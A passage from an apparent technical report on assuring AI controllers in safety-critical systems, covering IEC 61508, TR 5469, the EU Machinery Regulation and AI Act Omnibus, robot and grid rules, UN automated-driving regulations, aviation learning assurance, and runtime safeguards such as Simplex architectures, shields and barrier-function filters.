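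This is a sensible design, and it allows the use of models that would be very hard to justify inside the shutdown itself. But the level D claim needs care, because the AI and the shutdown can share hydrogen sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading. A falsely reassuring forecast could also delay an operator who would otherwise have acted, and the automatic shutdown would then have to act more often. An assessor might reasonably ask whether that makes the AI level C. The evidence for the forecasts is also preliminary, since the training data came from hydrogen releases in an open-ended test channel, not in a ship.

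In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, two researchers at a German occupational safety institute criticised a draft of the scheme because its usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A network that stops a slow conveyor and one that shuts down a chemical reactor can both be A1. The researchers also objected that the classes depend on whether standards can be applied to a technology rather than on the technology's own features, even though the lack of suitable standards was the reason for writing the report. This criticism is fair. A class reflects what assessors currently know how to check, so the same network could move from class III to class II when somebody publishes a convincing method. The hazard analysis has to determine how dangerous the network is.

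IEC 61508 recognises three steps for reducing risk: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 provides methods only for the second step. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little unless the supplier also gives the usage level, the class and the reasons for both.

### TS 22440 and the next edition

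The successor, the TS 22440 series, keeps the earlier report's title and has three parts, which will cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says that specialists in AI and functional safety are writing it together. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, developers should use the requirements alongside the existing functional safety standards. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a committee draft of Part 1 with an annex on AI-based software tools, which matters for levels B1 and B2.

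The series is still in development. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still found no published standard on the subject.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is also expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, and Part 2 reached IEC's final-draft stage on 29 May 2026. Draft text that BSI released for comment applies the standard to class I algorithms and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II algorithms. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of class II systems will have only one of the two documents they need. The draft text does not extend the standard to class III, so a developer who wants to use a class III network inside a safety function would still have to argue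 for its safety from first principles.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies directly in every member state, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but for some categories they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. These categories include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in systems. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives examples of AI devices that affect safety, including autonomous collision avoidance and cameras that detect people.

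"Self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning after delivery. It is unclear whether it also covers a network that is trained once and then frozen, which is what most developers build. The regulation's introductory text excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A frozen network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour. A cautious manufacturer would plan for outside assessment, since wrongly assuming that a frozen network is exempt could mean selling a machine without a certificate the law requires.

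The regulation also sets technical requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or some autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data can be kept for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

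An engineer can often satisfy the first requirement without proving anything about the network. For example, conventional joint limits can keep a robot arm inside its movement space whatever the network commands. The record of decisions is harder to use, because a log of a network's inputs and outputs may not show why it made a decision.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI safety components in products that need outside assessment. The maker of a machine with a learned collision-avoidance device would therefore have faced both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap when it took effect on 27 July 2026.

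Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by Section B. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under powers in the main law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

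The Machinery Regulation starts to apply more than 18 months before that deadline. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply fully in the meantime. Once harmonised standards for the AI Act exist, manufacturers may also follow those, and authorities will then presume that their high-risk AI meets the machinery requirements.

Critical infrastructure has a different timetable. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for these systems start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

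Owners will have to decide whether their controller counts as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, it does if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI controller that a utility buys to schedule generators more cheaply has no safety purpose, and the Omnibus states that optimising performance does not by itself count as a safety function. But the controller may still qualify if a bad schedule could black out a hospital. An introductory passage in the original AI Act complicates this, because it describes infrastructure safety components as systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, which hardly fits a main controller. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), reads the new definition as still covering AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A utility that claims to be exempt should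 at least record why a failure would not endanger anyone.

### The argument over the delay

The EU justified the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley notes that companies would otherwise have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks. A requirement for "accuracy" can produce a lot of paperwork and little safety if nobody has agreed how to measure it. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

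Civil society groups attacked the wider package of digital changes as a retreat from existing protections. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the high-risk requirements while AI was changing so quickly. The postponement increases the number of systems that may never have to comply, apart from those intended for public authorities. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new units of the same type and model. A supplier could sell the first unit of a water-treatment controller in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years.

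Waiting is easiest to justify for requirements that need an agreed measurement, such as robustness. It is much harder to justify for keeping logs or naming a person who can intervene, because companies could have started doing both without a new standard. The general safety laws that already apply to a plant still apply during the delay.

### Industrial robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and Part 2 is for the firm that builds the robot into a working installation. The 2025 edition states its functional safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition, adds cybersecurity, and includes most of an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by contract. The United States has no federal workplace regulation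 specifically for robots, so inspectors there rely on the employer's general duty to remove recognised hazards and can use such standards as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

One method in the specification for shared workspaces keeps a minimum distance between the robot and a person. In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time t_r to detect the person and react. The robot then takes time t_s to stop, travelling a distance d_s. C allows for how far someone can reach into the area before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

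Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, they need 1.1 metres between them, plus C and Z. If a slower vision network raises the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the distance grows by 0.52 metres. Like the tank inequality, this formula turns limits on computation and knowledge into physical space. It assumes that the network detects the person, which needs separate evidence.

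The formula also assumes that stopping makes the robot safe. An arm bolted to the floor can apply its brakes and hold still, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Without a finished standard, a humanoid's maker has to work from general machinery requirements and build its own safety argument about falls.

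A robot such as Figure's Helix 02 depends on a neural network for balance. If the robot works near people, the network helps prevent it from falling on them, so the maker can hardly claim that the network has no effect on safety. A fence is much easier to justify. If the fence stands further away than the robot can fall, and its gate stops the robot before anyone can come within reach, most of the safety argument no longer depends on the network.

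### Power grids and nuclear plants

The registered companies that own and operate North America's grid must follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the United States, the federal energy regulator approves these standards and can fine companies that violate them. A transmission operator that lets a line exceed its limits cannot escape responsibility by blaming an AI supplier.

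Some of the standards also restrict how far a company can automate its control room. Under NERC's standards, only people with its operator certificate may staff the positions that run the high-voltage grid in real time. Software can recommend actions, and protective relays have long acted automatically, but a company cannot replace its certified operators with an AI controller. NERC also requires operators to have procedures for checking the quality of their real-time data, and a monitor that warns them if the alarm software fails. During the blackout of August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. An AI system that filters alarms could also fail without operators noticing.

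NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI mainly as an aid to these operators and adds no requirements of its own. A company's most useful evidence is therefore a demonstration that its certified staff can recognise a bad recommendation and run the system without the AI.

A nuclear plant's licence conditions apply to AI systems just as they do to other equipment. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators published joint principles that advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the system has. A program that sorts maintenance reports needs far less evidence than one that moves control rods. The principles are not binding, and following them does not replace the regulator's approval where the licence requires it.

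### The CISA guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is for owners of critical infrastructure in general. It warns against letting language models make safety decisions because the models can invent plausible but false information. If an operator believes that information, they may leave a plant in an unsafe condition.

The agencies also advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, for safety reasons and because AI may respond too slowly. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that prompt a person to intervene, and they want owners to define when the system must return to conventional control.

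This advice applies directly to autonomous controllers. It suits a plant where temperatures change over minutes, but a person cannot approve motor commands that a robot issues 1,000 times a second. In such machines, people can only set limits beforehand and stop the machine afterwards. An owner who follows the advice strictly would leave fast control to conventional software. However, the agencies say "limit" and do not rule out active control.

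The guidance is voluntary and changes no existing legal duty, but owners can make parts of it binding through their contracts. The agencies recommend that vendors disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it may act improperly and let the operator disable it. Owners who want these commitments should ask for them before buying, since a vendor has little reason to add a way to disable the AI later.

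### Main instruments

| Sector | Instrument | Legal force | Date | Main evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for safety functions | IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law, licence or contract adopts it | 2010; third edition expected early 2027 | Failure rates that meet the SIL, records of disciplined development |
| All, for AI and safety functions | TR 5469 | Informative, with no requirements | January 2024 | None; it helps classify the AI's role and technology |
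| All, for AI and safety functions | TS 22440 series | Draft | In development in 2026 | Not final |
| EU machinery | Machinery Regulation | Law | 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Risk assessment and technical file; outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| EU critical infrastructure | AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it | Law | 2 December 2027 | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness |
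| Industrial robots | ISO 10218 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | 2025 | Risk assessment, tests of safety functions and stopping |
| Robots that balance | ISO 25785-1 | Draft | In development in 2025 | Not final |
| North American grid | NERC reliability standards | Binding on registered companies | In force | Certified operators, data checks, compliance records |
| Nuclear plants | Plant licence | Binding | In force | Safety analysis that satisfies the regulator |
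| Nuclear plants in Canada, the UK and the US | Joint AI principles | Voluntary | September 2024 | Analysis of failure consequences and autonomy |
| Critical infrastructure | CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | December 2025 | Tests outside production, monitoring, a way back to conventional control |

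## Meeting the rules for driverless vehicles and aircraft

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) in road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). An ADS performs the entire driving task while it is active. The two regulations have matching technical requirements, but they belong to different treaties and have different legal force.

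### Two treaties

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members generally approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and recognise one another's approvals. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving treaty members six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, reported that it would do so within about a month.

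GTR 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, neither of which has joined the 1958 treaty. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a record from the UN commission that hosts WP.29, lists 12 members that voted for GTR 26, including both countries, and three that abstained. The vote alone creates no duties for manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each member should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text. A member that decides it cannot do so gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

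### What a manufacturer must supply

The rules specify what an ADS must achieve but set few numerical limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must try to make it less severe. Uber's software in Tempe would have violated this last requirement, because its design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the severity of a crash.

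To show that a vehicle meets such requirements, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after sale. Auditors periodically examine this system to assess the company rather than the vehicle.

The main document is the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

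The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than track testing, but its results are useful only if the simulated cars, sensors and pedestrians behave enough like real ones. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the simulator is credible and explain its limitations. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

Each vehicle must also record safety-related data. An amendment that UNECE published in May 2026 specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. In Tempe, those images would have started before the radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. But they would not have shown that the software kept discarding her earlier positions, so an investigator would also need the software's internal records.

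After sale, the manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports serious occurrences to the authorities. Crashes are rare, so tracking warning signs is also useful. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN papers on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission test of two such indicators on records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier 88% of the time, and the time remaining before a collision would do so 83% of the time. Neither indicator would necessarily give early warning of a system that keeps its distance from cars but misclassifies pedestrians.

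In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. Until these mismatches are corrected, a manufacturer should prepare evidence for every requirement, including those that assessors have no instructions to check.

### The competent and careful driver

Under the new rules, an ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls this a central principle. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

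Some groups want automated vehicles to meet a higher safety standard than regulators have proposed. When the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on a British standard, they offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through fault, and something safer than the average driver. Some respondents considered all three too low. In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council asked for criteria stricter than the safety level in recent accident data for the same service and area. It warned that basing the criteria on decades-old national averages could let automated parking make car parks more dangerous.

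Engineers can turn the imagined driver into a calculation. Regulation 157, the UN's earlier rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", in the text that the legal database Lexploria reproduces. Its guidance includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, the gap this driver needs is

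d = v·t_d + v·t_b − a·t_b²/6 + (v − a·t_b/2)²/(2a)

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, t_d is the total delay of 1.15 seconds, t_b is the 0.6 seconds of build-up, and a is the full deceleration. The first term is the distance closed before braking, the next two cover the build-up, and the last covers full braking until the two speeds match. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the driver needs about 10 metres.

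An ADS that hits a car cutting in 12 metres ahead has therefore failed, because the model driver would have avoided the crash. At 8 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable. But a computer that started braking after half a second would need only 6.4 metres, so an ADS could meet the benchmark despite a crash that a reasonably quick machine could avoid. This is a good reason to treat the human driver as a minimum and also consider what the available technology can do.

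The model of a competent and careful driver covers few situations. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes its use when another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes ahead, and treats a vehicle that outperforms the model as safer than a competent and careful driver. That conclusion goes too far, because success in these situations is weak evidence that the vehicle would respond safely to a pedestrian crossing at night. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that existing rule-based models handle interactions among only one to three road users, and instead proposes learning a reference driver from large amounts of human driving data.

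*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the human data behind a learned reference can include unsafe habits and that learned predictors may give unreliable probabilities in rare situations. It says developers should state the dataset, the type of observer, how far ahead the model predicts and how they checked its probabilities. Without these details, an assessor cannot test a claim that the car drives "normally".

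The UN's draft guidance does not settle the dispute. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the human driver a general comparator and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it and account for national differences. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, check for particular behaviours, or do both, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement using different comparisons, and their approvals would not show which car is safer. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

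### Why the software must not learn while driving

Type approval assumes that the cars a manufacturer sells match the one it tested. If 10,000 cars each kept learning from their own journeys, they could soon be running 10,000 different controllers that nobody had tested and that the safety case no longer described.

WP.29's position predates the new regulations. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that developers validate AI before deployment, and that AI-related updates not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. Industry has accepted this. When a UN meeting discussed *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the international motoring federation FIA, the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval itself needs approval. Another expert praised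 *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), by the supplier and carmaker associations CLEPA and OICA, for its sequence of developing, testing, freezing and then deploying software.

The manufacturer can still improve a fleet with a frozen network by collecting recordings, retraining the network at its own site, testing the new version and sending it out as an update. But a car that meets a new kind of hazard one day will handle it no better the next. Freezing the network also doesn't prevent distribution shift, because the roads keep changing.

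Some cases are harder to classify. Few people would say a car is learning when it adjusts a setting as its brakes wear or a camera drifts out of alignment. The UN working group has listed "software parameter adaptation" for its next phase, which runs until 2029. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. This would get fixes onto the road sooner, but the authority would rely on the company to notice when an update makes something worse.

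Japan has raised the related problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. These systems may respond more flexibly and need less detailed maps, but investigators can struggle to find out why one crashed. Japan suggests identifying the issues before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

### The supporting ISO standards

Three ISO documents, which overlap but differ in emphasis, supply many of the engineering methods manufacturers need to produce the evidence. The newest, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), covers safety requirements for AI components in road vehicles, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that they are safe enough.

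| Document | Main concern | Example in a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and software faults | A memory fault corrupts the detector's output |
| ISO 21448 | A design that works as intended but is inadequate | The camera cannot pick out a person against low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses in the AI component | The training images include few people pushing bicycles |

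*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that gathering the documents required by such standards is no longer enough to justify releasing an automated vehicle, and that the manufacturer must also explain why those documents together show that the risk is acceptable. For example, an assessor could find that the detector's hardware, camera and training data each meet their own requirements and still not know whether the car will stop for a pedestrian.

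### The EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The EU has approved driverless vehicles since 2022, but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for one use, automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission described parking as the starting point for lifting the limit. A robotaxi maker could therefore meet the technical rules and still face the annual cap on registrations.

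In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which is specific to automated driving. Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, developers also have to check the law of each state where they operate.

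China helped to write GTR 26, as People's Daily's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports. In January, China's representative told a UN meeting that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case written for Regulation 185 may therefore need more evidence before the same car can be sold in China.

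The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. It makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives, so that the person inside is not prosecuted for the software's mistakes. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to apply the standard, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

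### Safety cases and fixed tests

The new UN regulations rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This suits driverless vehicles because they vary so much. A lorry on a motorway and a taxi in a snowy city face different hazards, and no practical list of tests could cover both completely. A developer can also train a network on a published test until it passes, without making it safer in other conditions. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) welcomes outcome-based, technology-neutral rules. The argument for them is sound, although CLEPA's members would sell the driverless technology.

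Fixed tests are easier to enforce than safety cases. A regulator can buy a car, repeat the test and get a result that does not depend on the manufacturer's written argument. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is one reason it is hard to build a safety case into them. The manufacturer chooses much of the argument and evidence in a safety case, and the assessor needs enough expertise to find what is missing. Mutual recognition makes a weak assessment more serious, because a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell in other countries.

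The EU's parking rules combine the two methods. They require safety evidence from the manufacturer and list test scenarios, for which the approval authority sets the pass criteria. In one scenario, testers put an object in the car's path at up to eight locations, including behind a curve and just past the top of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object.

However, the manufacturer specifies the object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If a system missed a crawling toddler, its maker could choose an object representing a taller child and pass. The authority can require additional conditions, and it should use that power to question the choice of object.

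Combining tests with safety cases seems better than relying on either alone. A test with a pedestrian at a marked crossing might not have exposed the fault in Uber's software, and a safety case would have exposed it only if somebody had asked about people crossing elsewhere. The manufacturer should predict in the safety case how the car will behave in such situations, and the authority should test some of those predictions without telling the manufacturer which ones.

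### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation rules set a stricter target, allowing a failure that could destroy a large airliner no more than about once per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly enough test hours to show that software meets this target, so certification relies on a disciplined development process. Under the main software standard, DO-178C, engineers trace code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise that code.

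These checks do not serve their purpose for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and testing the network on a few images may run every line of its code while revealing little about how it handles other images.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed additional steps, which it calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that their data covers them. They then test the trained model on data not used in training, and verify it again on the aircraft's own computer because engineers often compress a network to fit limited hardware, which can change its output.

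EASA's 2024 concept paper sorts AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person in a team, and Level 3 operates with little or no human supervision. The paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and, like the vehicle rules, does not cover systems that learn in operation. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

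The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a matching process standard, which they will publish as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still a draft in late 2025, and its first edition covers models whose training ends before they enter service. Until regulators accept a standard of this kind, applicants must agree on a method with them for each project.

Aviation regulators are accepting machine learning first as an assistant, while the road rules already allow for vehicles with no driver. This is partly because a car in trouble can usually stop within seconds, while an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A learned controller that flew an aircraft unsupervised would be at Level 3, for which the concept paper provides no method of approval.

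## Limiting what the AI controller is allowed to do

An owner can reduce what has to be proved about an AI controller by giving it less authority, but evidence is also needed for whatever checks or limits the AI.

### Four levels of authority

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three uses of AI in plant control: suggesting set points (target values) to operators, entering the set points itself, and moving the valves directly. For direct control, it also matters whether something independent of the AI checks its commands. One such check is a safety filter, which changes a proposed command only as much as needed to keep the machine in a safe set of states.

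| Authority | The AI's job at the petrol tank | What the assurer no longer has to prove | What the assurer still has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an operator | Recommends when to close the valve | That every recommendation is safe | That the operator has the time, information and skill to reject a bad one |
| Set points within fixed limits | Chooses a target level from a permitted range | That the AI chooses well within the range | That every permitted target, and every permitted change between targets, is safe |
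| Direct control under a safety filter | Moves the valve, with a check on each command | That the AI's own commands are always safe | That the filter works and the AI cannot bypass it |
| Trusted direct control | Moves the valve with no check | Nothing | That the AI meets the whole failure target |

Having the controller only advise an operator can look safer than it is, because an operator who has accepted 500 good recommendations in a row may not examine the next one closely. HSE assumes that people miss one alarm response in ten, which suggests that an assessor should give little credit to human review.

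Checking set points against fixed limits takes little computation, just a comparison. But set points that are safe separately can be unsafe together, such as a high target level and a high inflow, so the limits have to cover combinations.

Trusted direct control is hard to avoid in a walking robot, because any backup would also have to keep the robot upright, and there may be no simpler controller that can do so. Where a simple backup exists, engineers can build the rest of the system around it.

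### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind, the Simplex architecture, came from a problem with factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that rejected a better production process because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Running copies of the new program on several computers and taking a majority vote would not have reduced the risk, because every copy would have contained the same errors. Their architecture instead pairs the new software with a simpler controller that can take over.

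*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that engineers can prove correct and a fast one that they can't. They can still use the fast program if verified software prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, checks that its output is in order, and stops it if it takes too long. If the fast program fails, the slow one sorts the list.

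A steering command is harder to check because there may be no single correct one. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would leave the machine in. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and defines the recoverable set as the admissible states from which the backup can keep the machine in that set indefinitely.

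Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second (m/s), and its backup brakes as hard as the car can, at 5 m/s². The car needs 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at 10 m/s when it is 3 metres from the obstacle, its state is admissible, because the car has not hit anything, but no longer recoverable.

A Simplex system repeats these steps in every control cycle:

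1. The sensors measure the state, and the complex controller proposes a command.
2. The backup calculates its own command.
3. The decision module predicts where the complex controller's command would leave the machine at the next check.
4. If that state is recoverable, the decision module sends the complex controller's command. Otherwise it sends the backup's.
5. After a takeover, the complex controller regains control only once the machine is safely back inside the recoverable set.

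Suppose the car's system checks every 0.1 seconds and the AI issues a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car would have travelled 1.01 metres and would be moving at 10.2 m/s, so it would need another 10.4 metres to stop. The decision module therefore allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 11.4 metres away. A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on how much the state can change in one cycle, and switch to the backup whenever the machine leaves the smaller set.

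One inequality describes the recoverable set for this car, but other machines need an approximation. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses an ellipsoid, the set of states for which xᵀPx < 1, where x lists how far each quantity is from its target and P is a matrix that engineers calculate for the chosen backup controller. A small computer can check this condition quickly, but the ellipsoid may leave out many states from which the backup could recover, causing the backup to take over earlier than necessary.

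Another method is to calculate during operation where the machine could go next. The car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to its safety controller if the positions it could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach. This method accounts for the current situation but needs much more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions calculated in advance take very little computation to check, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of those calculations.

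Engineers disagree on how much to prove about the backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school thoroughly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that the complex controller needs less proof. Another assumes nothing about the backup and checks its plans while the machine is running.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Before accepting a command, the system checks a sequence of commands that starts with it and ends in a safe state. If the check fails or runs out of time, the machine follows the last sequence that passed. In the paper's simulations, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. This method can use backups that nobody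 can verify in advance. But a stored plan depends on predictions of how others will move, so it may become unsafe if, for example, a pedestrian steps onto a road that was clear when the plan was checked.

Whichever approach engineers choose, they have to protect the trusted parts from the untrusted ones. According to Sha, they must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, that the backup always runs on time, and that the backup works correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. In the 1995 design, the complex controller runs in its own memory and can reach the machinery only through the safety unit, which can also have priority on the processor.

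Sha and his colleagues demonstrated the design on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software and insert any bug they liked. They report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse. This is convincing evidence that the design protects against software bugs, though a pendulum is unusually well understood.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. When a learned controller replaces a conventional one, the conventional controller is often a good candidate for the backup.

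### Shields

A shield applies this idea to a machine that engineers can describe as a finite list of states and actions. It works backwards from the forbidden states and removes any action that could make one of them unavoidable.

Suppose engineers divide the petrol tank into ten levels. At most one level of petrol enters per step, and the valve takes two steps to close. If the controller orders the valve shut at level 8, the tank reaches level 10 at most. If it waits one more step, the tank could overflow. The shield therefore removes "keep open" from the AI's choices at level 8 and above, but leaves it free to choose below that.

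A shield can also enforce the order of events, such as never starting a pump before its outlet valve is open. Developers can use a shield during training too, so that the AI can learn which actions are unsafe without causing an accident.

The list of states can quickly become too long to process. Ten quantities that can each take 100 values have 10²⁰ combinations. Shields therefore work better for decisions such as which valve to open or whether to change lanes than for continuous motor control.

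### A braking filter

Under the Simplex rule, the car can drive at full speed until it is about 11 metres from the obstacle and then brake as hard as it can. A safety filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. The barrier function is a number h that measures the safety margin, which must not fall below zero. For the car, with distance d, speed v and maximum braking a,

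h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

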